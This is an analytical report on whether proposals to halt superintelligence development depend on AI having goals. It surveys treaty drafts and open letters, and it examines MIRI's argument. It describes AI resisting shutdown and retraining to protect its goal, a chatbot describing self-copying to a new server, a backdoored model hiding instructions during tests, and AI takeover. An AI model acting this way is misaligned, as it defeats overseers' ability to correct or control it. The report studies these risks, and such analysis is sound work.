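# Do calls for an international halt on superintelligence depend on AI having goals?

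## What a halt would stop and what it means for an AI to want something

Since 2023, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties, bills and public statements to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The best-known argument for stopping starts from the prediction that such systems will pursue their own goals, whether or not anyone gave them those goals, and will disempower or kill people in doing so. The part about goals is the goal premise, and people disagree about how much of the case for stopping depends on it.

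Some critics think nearly all of the case for a halt depends on AI having goals. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, responds to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that a computer follows instructions and has no desires, so the book's forecast "substitutes metaphor for mechanism". In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry answers "nothing much".

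Many supporters of a halt reply that their case never relied on AI wanting anything. The preamble to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security risks and possible extinction, but does not mention what an AI might want. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they are motivated mainly by fear of AI systems taking over, but add that people without that fear may also support a halt. The disagreement matters in practice because, if researchers showed that superhuman systems have no goals of their own, a government that had signed a halt would need to know whether it still had a reason to stay in.

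Two organisations come up throughout this report. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and his co-authors work, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It was founded in 2000 and shifted from technical safety research towards policy and communications in 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), founded in 2014, is a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm.

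### Superintelligence and the ways to restrain it

Definitions of superintelligence vary somewhat. FLI's statement describes systems that outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's press release for it uses "most". MIRI's *The Problem* extends the comparison to economic, scientific and military capacities. *Article II* of the draft treaty on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book instead counts an AI as superintelligent if it could plan and successfully carry out the destruction of humanity. This definition is based on ability, so it includes a system that could destroy humanity but never would.

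Nobody can safely run such a test, and Boudry cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's complaint that the term is incoherent. Treaty drafters avoid the problem by regulating training compute, which they can count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model, and the drafts treat it as a stand-in for capability.

A halt is an internationally enforced stop to the development of more capable general AI, lasting until stated conditions are met. Scher and colleagues propose an agreement under which states would forbid training runs above a compute ceiling, along with research that would let developers reach the same capability with less computing. People could still use existing models, and companies could still build narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The stop would come well before superintelligence, because they also want to prevent AI that could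 automate AI research and so speed up later development. They expect that the halt could last decades, and suggest lifting it when alignment research (the work of directing AI systems at intended objectives) has succeeded consistently for years and strong controls on misuse exist. World leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) distinguishes a halt from an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let the world impose a halt on demand. A government could help build this infrastructure without having decided to use it.

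A temporary pause, unlike a halt, ends on a set date. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they doubt it would be enough. At the other extreme is a permanent ban, such as the one in the bill Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). FLI's statement, by contrast, allows for its prohibition to end, and one signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, emphasizes this. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes him as denying that it is a ban "or even a moratorium in the usual sense"; he regards it as a demand for adequate safety measures. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI endorsed another option, "pacing", in September 2026. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, dismisses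 it in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, arguing that a slower approach would still lead to superintelligence.

Licensing lets developers go ahead if they satisfy a regulator. A single treaty can combine licensing-style regulation of smaller systems with a halt on the largest ones. Under the draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), states would regulate AI systems beyond a "Danger Threshold" and would not develop any beyond a higher "Moratorium Threshold".

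A ban on particular uses forbids certain applications of AI but does not restrict its development. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its proposed agreement describes how the United States and China might start with a pledge of this kind, not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Such a pledge works if people decide what the system does, but it restrains only people, so it would not stop a system that pursues ends nobody gave it. A halt avoids this problem because it applies before the system exists.

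### Misalignment and loss of control

Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or humanity intend. This definition assumes the system pursues something, even if only for the length of a task.

Loss of control is broader. It means a lasting loss of humanity's ability to steer its own future, whether or not AI systems seek it. This could happen through an AI takeover, in which systems act to gain power, or through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture although no system is seeking power.

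Writers define loss of control differently, and not every definition assumes that AI has goals. Barnett and Scher describe it as AI disempowering humanity in pursuit of goals that conflict with the collective interest. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, Lord Hunt passes on a more neutral definition from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear way to regain it. Showing that AI has no goals would rule out loss of control as Barnett and Scher define it, but the scenario Hunt cites could still happen.

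### Four senses of "want"

Suppose someone asks a software assistant to book a restaurant table. Does the assistant want the table? The question could mean at least four things.

The remark that computers have no desires could be about felt desire. The person who asked looks forward to the meal and will be disappointed if it falls through, but the assistant wants the table in this sense only if missing out would feel like something to it. Advocates of a halt do not claim that AI has such feelings. In *Learning to Want*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares leave open whether it will, and use "want" only to describe behaviour. If the remark is about feelings, then, it does not affect their argument.

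They mean goal-directed behaviour, which is persistently steering events toward a particular outcome and adapting when obstacles appear. For example, an assistant booking a restaurant might find the first one full and try another. If that one takes bookings only by telephone, the assistant phones, then checks every hour for cancellations elsewhere. MIRI's standard illustration is the chess program Stockfish, which keeps playing to win and changes its plan whenever the opponent interferes.

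The Computational Complexity post accepts that AI may seem to behave this way, but attributes the behaviour to training and does not count it as evidence of independent agency. The behaviour's origin matters for whether developers can predict or correct a system, but the behaviour affects anyone in the system's way regardless of its origin. The post's stronger objection is that the book starts by reasoning about AI as though it had preferences and ends by assuming that it does. Persisting with one dinner booking is very different from having lasting goals, and inferring the second from the first requires a further argument.

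A system has coherent goals if its choices serve the same ends across situations and over time. An assistant with coherent goals would book Saturday's restaurant table, buy Monday's train tickets and renew next month's insurance to serve the same purpose, which might be saving its user money or something nobody intended. An assistant without them might book the cheapest table in town on Saturday and then, after a differently worded request, buy a first-class ticket on Monday.

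Boudry sees this as the crux of the whole debate. He argues that evolved creatures have drives that hold in every context and come with a sense of self and an urge to preserve it, whereas the "goals" of digital systems are narrow and depend on context. His contrast is useful, but it groups several properties that need not occur together. A system could be consistent over time without any sense of self, and it could resist being switched off without an urge to live.

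Finally, a person may give a system a goal that lasts only as long as a task. In the dinner case, the user asks the assistant to book a table, and the assistant has nothing left to do once the confirmation arrives. Boudry expects AI systems to stay like this and sit there "until the end of time" if nobody asks them anything. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton thinks a goal given by a user can lead to others. He told the interviewer in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) that an agent able to create subgoals will work out that it must survive to finish what people gave it to do. An assistant watching for cancellations until Saturday, for example, is more likely to get the table if nobody switches it off on Friday.

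Hinton was defending his interpretation of an episode in which a chatbot described how it might copy itself to a new server. The chatbot had been told to pursue its goal at all costs because nothing else mattered. The episode is therefore weak evidence that such a drive arises without prompting, but Hinton's reasoning about subgoals does not depend on it.

The premise that a superintelligent AI would have goals means that it would pursue ends no user set, whether or not it felt desire. This would be most alarming if those ends were also coherent. Whether superhuman ability brings such goals is a separate dispute.

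### What a system without coherent goals might be like

People who deny that superintelligent systems will have coherent goals can have very different machines in mind.

One is an obedient tool, which books the table, reports back and waits. The AI scholar Jerry Kaplan, whom Boudry quotes, sees no reason for a superintelligent system to do anything else. If he is right, AI takeover is not a risk, and the danger comes from whoever gives the orders. Scher and colleagues attribute most of the large-scale risks they list, including cyberattacks, new biological weapons and mass surveillance, to AI systems as increasingly capable tools, although they think humanity could probably survive those risks. They also warn that an aligned superintelligence built under present conditions might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology, a problem that obedience makes worse.

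An AI might also act erratically, like an assistant that books four tables, cancels two of them and writes to the other diners. Such a system would be bad at a long campaign against humanity, which requires sticking to a purpose, but it could do great damage in an afternoon if it were in charge of a power grid. It is unclear whether such a system could be superintelligent. *The Problem* links chatbots' weakness at long projects to their lack of goal orientation, and if that link holds, a system too erratic to keep to a purpose would fail many of the tasks that define superintelligence. But the link may not hold for short tasks, and short tasks can do a great deal of harm.

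Other systems have aims that change with context. The assistant pursues each request with full determination, but its aim depends on the wording, the user and the setting. If a user tells it that this dinner matters more than anything, it might forge another party's cancellation. Boudry, following the researcher Eric Drexler, points out that developers increasingly assemble systems from dozens of models that start up on demand and coordinate with no persistent entity behind them. This design makes a plot lasting years less likely, but it does little to prevent harm within a single task. It also makes testing harder, because good conduct in one setting is poor evidence of good conduct in the next.

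A critic who shows that AI lacks coherent goals still has to explain which dangers that rules out. Boudry himself supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents into the wild because, like viruses, they could do great damage without wanting anything.

### Three ways to depend on the goal premise

"Relying on" the premise that AI would have goals is as ambiguous as "wanting". The plainest case is logical dependence, where the conclusion does not follow without the premise. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay for the magazine Persuasion, Miotti argues that superintelligent systems would be "agents able to pursue their own objectives" rather than tools, and would be beyond human control. Without that claim, his contrast with nuclear weapons, which people do control, no longer works as he states it. The conclusion might still hold on other grounds,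 such as misuse, but that would require a separate argument.

A proposal can also depend on a premise because belief in the premise motivated it. This is true of MIRI's proposal, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but it settles little about the proposal itself. Barnett and Scher tell readers who are sceptical about alignment that the machinery for a halt would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. Those reasons are just as strong when the people giving them have a different motive. If the premise proved false, MIRI might lose much of its motive for a halt, but a government worried about terrorism would still have its own.

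The third kind of dependence is in the wording of a treaty, which might not work as intended if its clauses assume that AI has goals and that premise is false. MIRI's drafts mostly avoid this. *Article I* of the treaty on the book's website forbids states to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means, and Article II defines superintelligence by ability. Other plans come closer to depending on the premise. *Keep the Future Human*, a plan by FLI's co-founder Anthony Aguirre, would attach heavier legal liability to systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence, according to the summary in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025). An assistant can be autonomous without having goals of its own, since it can work unsupervised on a task that somebody set. Even so, a superhuman assistant that acted only on request, one step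 at a time, might escape a clause about autonomy, though Article II would cover it if it were capable enough.

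## What the proposals of 2023 to 2025 demand, and the reasons they give

The main public calls to stop advanced AI appear in eight texts published between March 2023 and November 2025. The shortest is a single sentence, and the longest is a treaty of fifteen articles with commentary on each.

A reason for stopping depends on the premise that AI has goals if the harm could come about only through AI pursuing ends that nobody gave it. The risk of a takeover by AI systems acting for themselves depends on that premise, but the risk of mass unemployment does not, because employers can replace their staff with machines that do exactly as they are told. Extinction and loss of control are harder to classify because either could follow from an AI with its own goals or from people misusing or over-trusting an AI that has none, and several of the texts name the outcome but not the cause.

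### From a six-month pause to a twenty-year ban

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The signatories gave their reasons as questions, asking whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate even the fulfilling jobs, build nonhuman minds that might outnumber and replace them, and risk losing control of civilisation. They added that unelected technology executives should not make such decisions.

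Propaganda, job loss and the loss of control of civilisation do not strictly require AI to have goals. People can use an obedient machine to make propaganda or to replace workers. An AI with its own goals might seize control of civilisation, but people could also lose control through gradual disempowerment.

Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little and did not sign it. In a TIME article the following week, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. States would shut down the large clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as algorithms improved. He wrote that they should also be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

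His main reason is that a superhuman AI built under present conditions would kill everyone. He expects it to be indifferent to people and to use the matter they are made of for something else. This argument assumes that the AI has goals, since on his account an indifferent AI is lethal only because it is pursuing one. He also gives a reason that does not depend on goals. Nobody can tell whether these systems are self-aware, and he argues that developers who cannot answer that question do not know what they are doing and should stop.

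In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It does not call for a halt, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it while their companies continued to build AI. It also does not say how AI would cause extinction. Scher and colleagues nevertheless cite it as support for their claim of a broad consensus about the danger of *misaligned* AI. The statement is not that specific, because somebody who worried only about terrorists using AI to engineer a pandemic could also have signed it.

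The draft treaty for a global compute cap, which Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil published in November 2023, put the demand into legal form. Besides the two compute thresholds, it would require states to prepare emergency response plans, protect whistleblowers and negotiate the creation of an agency to enforce the cap. It has no end date, though states could revise the cap as the technology changed. It aims to prevent catastrophes from advanced AI, up to and including extinction. The cap would apply to any model trained with enough compute, regardless of the model's other properties.

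*A Narrow Path*, a plan that Miotti and three co-authors published in 2024, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years. Governments would ban superintelligence itself, AI able to break out of its computing environment, and AI that improves other AI at machine speed, and they would license much other AI. The main reason given is the risk that people lose control of AI and go extinct. Here too the bans apply to abilities, so a system able to break out would be illegal even if it would only do so on a user's orders.

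### The *Statement on Superintelligence*

The Future of Life Institute returned to the subject on 22 October 2025 with its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg covered the launch that day in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), although the press release on the institute's site is now dated March 2026.

The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports going ahead. It proposes no compute threshold or enforcement body.

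If researchers showed that a superintelligent system would have no goals of its own, scientists might agree more readily that people could control it. They would still have to agree that developers would build it safely, which includes preventing accidents and misuse. The public could also withhold its consent for any reason, including concern about jobs. Whether the system has goals could therefore affect how soon the first condition, scientific agreement, was met, but it has no direct bearing on the second, public consent.

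The Future of Life Institute's preamble lists economic obsolescence, lost freedoms and national security risks, all of which an obedient superintelligence could bring about in the hands of a few companies or a police state. The list ends with extinction, but the preamble does not specify how that would happen. It contrasts superintelligence with AI "tools", which may hint at systems that act for themselves, but it describes superintelligence purely by performance.

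This range of dangers helped the statement attract signatures. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported more than 50,000 and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from the left and the right. The statement's site showed 71,390 signatures in late July 2026.

The signatories whom Hardin quotes in the press release give different reasons. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants scientists to work out how to design AI that cannot harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use", and wants the public to have more say. His mention of misalignment assumes a system that pursues something. Jon Wolfsthal, who has worked at the US National Security Council, asks for proof that the technology "cannot escape human control". Most of the others give reasons that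 would still apply if AI had no goals. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, objects that companies are designing AI to replace people and never asked humanity about it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore calls building superintelligent machines immoral as well as dangerous. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complains of AI that grooms children and makes fortunes from advertising.

In a poll of Americans that the institute released with the statement, 64% thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% favoured robust regulation, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. He seems to have counted everyone outside the 5%, which would include people who want some regulation or have no opinion. The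 64% is a better guide to support for the statement, but it concerns safety and control, so it does not measure how many respondents think AI will have goals.

### The reasons in MIRI's two drafts

MIRI published two treaty drafts in the autumn of 2025. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* appeared on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September, the month the book came out. The draft's commentary describes the aim as preventing "rogue artificial superintelligence", and the only harm its preamble mentions is the death of everyone.

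In November, Scher and colleagues published a revised version as part of a longer report, which gives many more reasons. Rapid automation could destabilise economies. New military capabilities could undermine nuclear deterrence and reward whoever strikes first. They also warn that people could use AI as a tool for cyberattacks, biological weapons and police states. They doubt that society could adapt by building defences, because some technologies favour the attacker and others leave a dangerous period before defenders catch up. None of these reasons depends on the premise that AI has goals.

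The reason that advocates of a halt consider gravest depends on AI having goals. They fear that AI will stop being a passive tool and permanently disempower humanity, which they think would plausibly end in extinction. Such an AI might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival. Either way, it would be pursuing a goal. They expect this because developers' training methods give nobody a way to set a model's goals directly.

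Advocates of a halt also argue from the probability of catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of people who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% put the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if AI came to outperform humans at everything. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. Scher and colleagues call even 10% unacceptable, noting that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely. The argument works for any cause of extinction, so people who disagree about the cause can all support it. But the figures do not separate deaths caused by an AI's own goals from deaths caused by people using AI, so a reader who rejects the premise that AI will have goals cannot tell how much of the 10% risk remains.

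| Text | What it would stop | For how long | Reasons given | Which reasons need the goal premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLI's pause letter, March 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | Propaganda, lost jobs, replacement of people, loss of control, unelected decision-makers | None; replacement and loss of control could have either cause |
| Yudkowsky in TIME, March 2023 | Large training runs everywhere | Indefinitely | Death of everyone; developers' ignorance of what they are building | Death of everyone |
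| CAIS statement, May 2023 | Nothing | Not applicable | Extinction | None, since it names no cause |
| Global compute cap, November 2023 | Development above a compute ceiling | No end date | Catastrophe, up to extinction | Depends on the cause of the catastrophe |
| *A Narrow Path*, 2024 | Superintelligence and some abilities that could lead to it | Twenty years | Extinction after loss of control | Depends on how people lose control |
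| If Anyone Builds It draft, September 2025 | Training above 10^24 FLOP and research towards superintelligence | Unlimited | Death of everyone | None in the preamble; the commentary fears "rogue" AI |
| FLI's *Statement on Superintelligence*, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree it is safe and the public accepts it, at the earliest | Obsolescence, lost freedoms, national security, extinction | None; loss of control and extinction could have either cause |
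| Scher and colleagues, November 2025 | As in September, with a narrower research ban | Unlimited in the articles; potentially decades in the report | Takeover and extinction, unemployment, war, misuse, concentrated power | Takeover, and extinction through it |

### What MIRI's rules count

Both MIRI drafts define superintelligence by its ability to destroy humanity. Nobody can safely test for that ability, so most of the drafts' working rules concern computation and hardware.

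The November agreement would let a company train a model without permission if the training took fewer than 10^22 operations. Between 10^22 and 10^24, the company would first have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the computing involved. Inspectors from the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing, on site, after checking that it used only techniques from an approved list. Training runs above 10^24 operations would be illegal. A company could use no more than 10^23 operations to improve a model that existed before the agreement.

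These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, three times the ceiling. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. They set the ceiling this low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system and because they expect algorithms to improve before any treaty takes effect.

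Inspectors can enforce a limit on operations only if they know where the chips are. The drafts measure hardware in H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, and require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI compares such a cluster to one at a well-funded university laboratory. At a realistic speed, they would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would reach 10^24 in under three hours. Someone who stays just below the hardware limit would therefore struggle to hide a prohibited training run, though they could hide a small one.

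The compute limits would weaken quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 10^22 in a little over four years, and its developers would not need approval. So the drafts also restrict research into more efficient training, training spread across many sites, and better AI chips.

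No step in this process requires anyone to find out whether a model has goals. The drafters say they would have preferred to regulate by capability, but they count operations because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. The "aim" in the definitions refers to the aims of people. If a developer exceeds the limits without authorisation, the other parties are to assume that the developer is trying to build superintelligence. The drafts allow states to respond to such attempts with sanctions, cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. A state could therefore lawfully attack a data centre under the agreement without showing that the system inside would have had goals.

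A model's conduct does matter in one clause. If monitoring of an approved run reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", officials can pause the run until they think it is safe to continue. They might well do so if a model schemed to avoid being switched off, but they could equally do so if it gave good advice on making nerve gas. The clause does not exempt a model just because it shows no sign of having goals.

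Officials may also exempt runs above the ceiling for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities they consider safe. Evidence that a system had no goals might help an applicant, but the drafts do not mention it as a ground for exemption.

### What changed between September and November

The two drafts have nearly the same preamble, the same definition of superintelligence and the same numerical limits. They differ most over who is in charge. The If Anyone Builds It draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency open to all states. Its fifteen-member council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and would take most decisions by majority vote. Scher and colleagues' draft starts with a council of two, the United States and China, which must agree on every new measure. Either country could therefore block a short-notice inspection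 on its own territory, which a majority could order under the If Anyone Builds It draft. To make up for this, the two governments would also use their own intelligence services to check on each other.

The November version is stricter about mid-sized training runs. Under the September version, a developer who reported a run and heard nothing for thirty days could go ahead. The November version added the list of approved techniques and the requirement for written consent from both countries' inspectors.

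The November text is more lenient on research. The September draft restricts any improvement to the methods behind leading models that would make them more capable or efficient, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. The November text restricts only work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify, and it expressly permits research on applications such as medical diagnosis. Its test is whether research advances general cognitive ability, so a proposal to build a generally capable system would be forbidden even if the system had no goals.

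### Where the feared outcome comes in

In the preamble, the parties say they are alarmed that superintelligence "would lead to the deaths of all people" and convinced that the restrictions will make this less likely. The preamble does not mention misalignment or goals. It also omits unemployment, war and concentrated power, which Scher and colleagues discuss at length elsewhere in their report. A government that joined because of those other risks would take on the same obligations, although the text it signed would mention only extinction.

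The premise that AI has goals matters more to when the halt would end. Scher and colleagues suggest four conditions for lifting the restrictions: years of successful alignment research, strong controls on misuse, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and a cautious development project under global monitoring.

The research record and the consensus matter because people fear that AI will pursue the wrong goals. If AI turned out to have no goals of its own, developers would still need to make it follow instructions reliably, a smaller problem that researchers might solve sooner. The controls on misuse and the monitored project would be just as hard to achieve.

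Without the premise that AI has goals, the report by Scher and colleagues still supports a halt, but it offers much less support for one that lasts decades. They want to allow for decades mainly because they think alignment may be very difficult. They also argue that power concentration, misuse and unemployment would need attention even if alignment proved easy, and that leaders would probably want "at least years" to deal with them.

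None of the four conditions appears in the treaty articles. Both drafts are of unlimited duration, and the September draft has no exit conditions. According to its commentary, any agreement on how AI development might resume would be negotiated separately. Under the November draft, the United States and China could agree to raise the compute thresholds at any time, without first having to establish that alignment had succeeded.

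A single government that changed its mind would face more obstacles. It could withdraw only if it decided that extraordinary events had "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". Discovering that AI has no goals would be good news, so to meet that condition the government would have to argue that forgoing a technology it now considered safe had become a threat to the nation. It would then have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it could face sanctions or attack if it began work on superintelligence.

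## MIRI's argument from goal-directed behaviour to a halt

MIRI makes its case against building superintelligence most briefly in *The Problem*, and Yudkowsky and Soares make it at greater length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The two versions share five premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers can build superintelligence, perhaps soon.
2. A superintelligent system will very probably behave in goal-directed ways.
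3. Current training methods will not give it the goals its developers intend.
4. Nearly any other goal gives it reason to resist correction and shutdown, and to take resources that people need.
5. It would win the resulting conflict.
6. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence until scientists agree that people can do so without destroying themselves.

The proposed halt is temporary. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, a page of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, once it understands the technology far better.

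MIRI argues that superintelligence is reachable, starting with the advantages of hardware. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding chips to a computer is easier than evolving a larger brain, because a baby's skull has to fit through the birth canal. AI that helps with AI research could also speed up its own improvement. MIRI cites the board game Go, in which programs went from losing to every professional to beating the best of them in about a year. Go is a favourable example, since chess programs took some thirty years to get from beating amateurs to beating the world champion. Computers overtook people in both games, but it is harder to predict how quickly that will happen than whether it will.

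MIRI expects goal-directed behaviour because it thinks long, difficult projects require the same persistence that makes a chess program hard to beat. MIRI's claim that training will produce the wrong goals rests instead on how models are made. Developers run an algorithm that adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody can tell from the numbers what the model's goals are.

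Researchers divide the resulting problem in two. Outer alignment means choosing a goal that would be safe if the system pursued it, and inner alignment means getting any chosen goal into the system. MIRI considers inner alignment the more basic difficulty and illustrates it with evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but people ended up with a taste for sugar and fat, which led them to good food until they invented junk food. Similarly, a model might learn to pursue something that correlated with high scores in training but stops doing so later. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Why does Sable end up thinking the way it does?*, a page about the fictional AI in their book, that even a small mismatch of this kind would be enough for an AI to prefer a world without people.

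The premise about winning a conflict relies on speed. MIRI pictures, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than ordinary people and never sleep. They would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that experiments would slow them down, but expects them to need fewer experiments and to build very small machines that run experiments quickly.

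### From a ball on a hill to people as obstacles

Suppose an AI has the goal of moving a ball up a hill. If a wall blocks the slope, the AI will look for a way over, round or through it. MIRI argues that a person standing on the slope is an obstacle in the same sense. The AI compares plans by how likely they are to get the ball to the top, and nothing in that goal makes pushing aside a person worse than pushing aside a wall.

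Developers want an AI to persist in getting past obstacles. To stop it from treating people as obstacles too, they would have to give it a further goal that concerns people, and MIRI thinks they do not know how to do that reliably.

Suppose an AI is trying to get a ball to the top of a hill, and an operator elsewhere can switch the AI off. The ball has a 95% chance of reaching the top if the AI keeps running, and a 10% chance if the operator switches it off halfway. An AI that chooses plans only by the ball's chance of reaching the top will favour one that keeps the operator away from the switch, even if it does not fear death. In *Terminal Goals and Instrumental Goals*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a robot that avoids being flattened by a truck only because a flattened robot cannot fetch the coffee.

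The same reasoning applies if the operator wants to change the AI's goal, for example by retraining it to paint fences. The AI evaluates this plan by its present goal, and an AI that paints fences will not move the ball, so retraining scores about as badly as shutdown. This is why MIRI thinks developers cannot count on correcting a powerful system's goals after discovering a mistake.

More energy, more computers and fewer rivals would also help with most goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, Yudkowsky and Soares compare these to fuel, which drivers need wherever they are going. People are potential rivals because they could build a second superintelligence with different goals, so the first has a reason to act before they do. It might also kill people unintentionally. MIRI suggests that the heat and waste from its rapidly growing machinery could make the Earth uninhabitable within months.

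The ball example doesn't specify when the task ends. An AI that has to push the ball up once and then stop has no reason to protect itself afterwards. Only an open-ended goal, such as keeping the ball at the top forever or moving as many balls as possible, would motivate a lasting struggle with humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have many preferences, including some that it could always satisfy further with more resources. The AI must also be powerful enough that removing people is easier than working with them. MIRI accepts that a less intelligent AI with the same goal might be only a nuisance.

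### Why one failure would be final

Developers usually make AI systems work by correcting them after they fail. MIRI thinks this method would not work with superintelligence, because a system with the wrong goals would resist correction and because the first serious mistake could leave no one alive to learn from it.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *A Closer Look at Before and After* that testing an AI before it becomes dangerous is not enough, because developers need to know how it will behave once it is able to kill everyone, and they cannot safely test that. They compare this to making a co-worker, Bob, mock dictator of a town before deciding whether to make him dictator of the country. Bob's good behaviour in the town is weak evidence of what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out.

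Developers might instead trick an AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this would test only an AI that is easy enough to fool. MIRI also cites *Sleeper Agents*, an experiment that Anthropic published in January 2024, in which a model kept secret instructions hidden during evaluations. The experiment is good evidence that tests can miss a hidden aim, but because the researchers planted the instructions themselves, it does not show that a model will develop such an aim unprompted.

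The argument about testing doesn't always require a deceptive AI. Yudkowsky and Soares also ask readers to imagine that aliens will destroy the Earth unless people deliver a package to a distant planet at close to the speed of light. Nothing in this story is trying to mislead the engineers, but if they knew only Newton's physics, they would fail despite its centuries of successful predictions, because the theory breaks down at such speeds.

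MIRI argues that containing a misaligned superintelligence by burying it underground with no network connection would make it useless to its developers. It also doubts that a well-funded crash programme would solve alignment, because too few experts could recognise a fatal flaw in a proposed solution. MIRI therefore asks for a halt rather than more safety research alongside continued development.

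### The estimate of 90%

MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near term. MIRI does not present a calculation behind this judgement. Other prominent researchers have given lower or wider estimates. Geoffrey Hinton has said that 10% over twenty years would be a reasonable figure to give governments, and on another occasion that he actually thought the risk was more than 50%. Jan Leike, then leading OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, said in August 2023 that it was probably between 10% and 90%.

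If extinction requires all five premises to be true, it cannot be more likely than the least likely premise, so an estimate above 90% requires more than 90% confidence in each. If the doubt is spread evenly, reaching 90% overall requires about 98% confidence in each premise, given the ones before it.

If a reader is 98% sure of each of the other four premises but gives only even odds that a superintelligence would have goals, the reader's estimate falls to about 46%. That is far below MIRI's estimate but far above the 10% that Scher and colleagues already call unacceptable. To get below 10%, the reader would have to put the chance of goals under about 11%. Even odds on goals, on training going wrong and on the AI winning would bring the estimate down to about 12%. None of these figures includes extinction by other routes, such as people using AI to make a biological weapon.

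### The argument without coherent goals

One way to test how much the argument depends on goals is to suppose that a superintelligence has no coherent ones. MIRI would object that such a system is barely possible, since it considers goal-directed behaviour "very close to necessary" for superintelligence. Kelsey Piper, reviewing the book in The Argument (*If someone builds it, will everyone die?*), complains that Yudkowsky and Soares assume this more than they argue for it. She thinks most intelligent disagreement with them is about whether companies could simply build a much better ChatGPT. If companies could, some of the argument's premises would hold up better than others.

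The claim that developers can build superintelligence doesn't depend on AI having goals, except that MIRI doubts ability can come without them. Chips are just as fast if an AI has no goals, and it can still help with AI research when someone tells it to.

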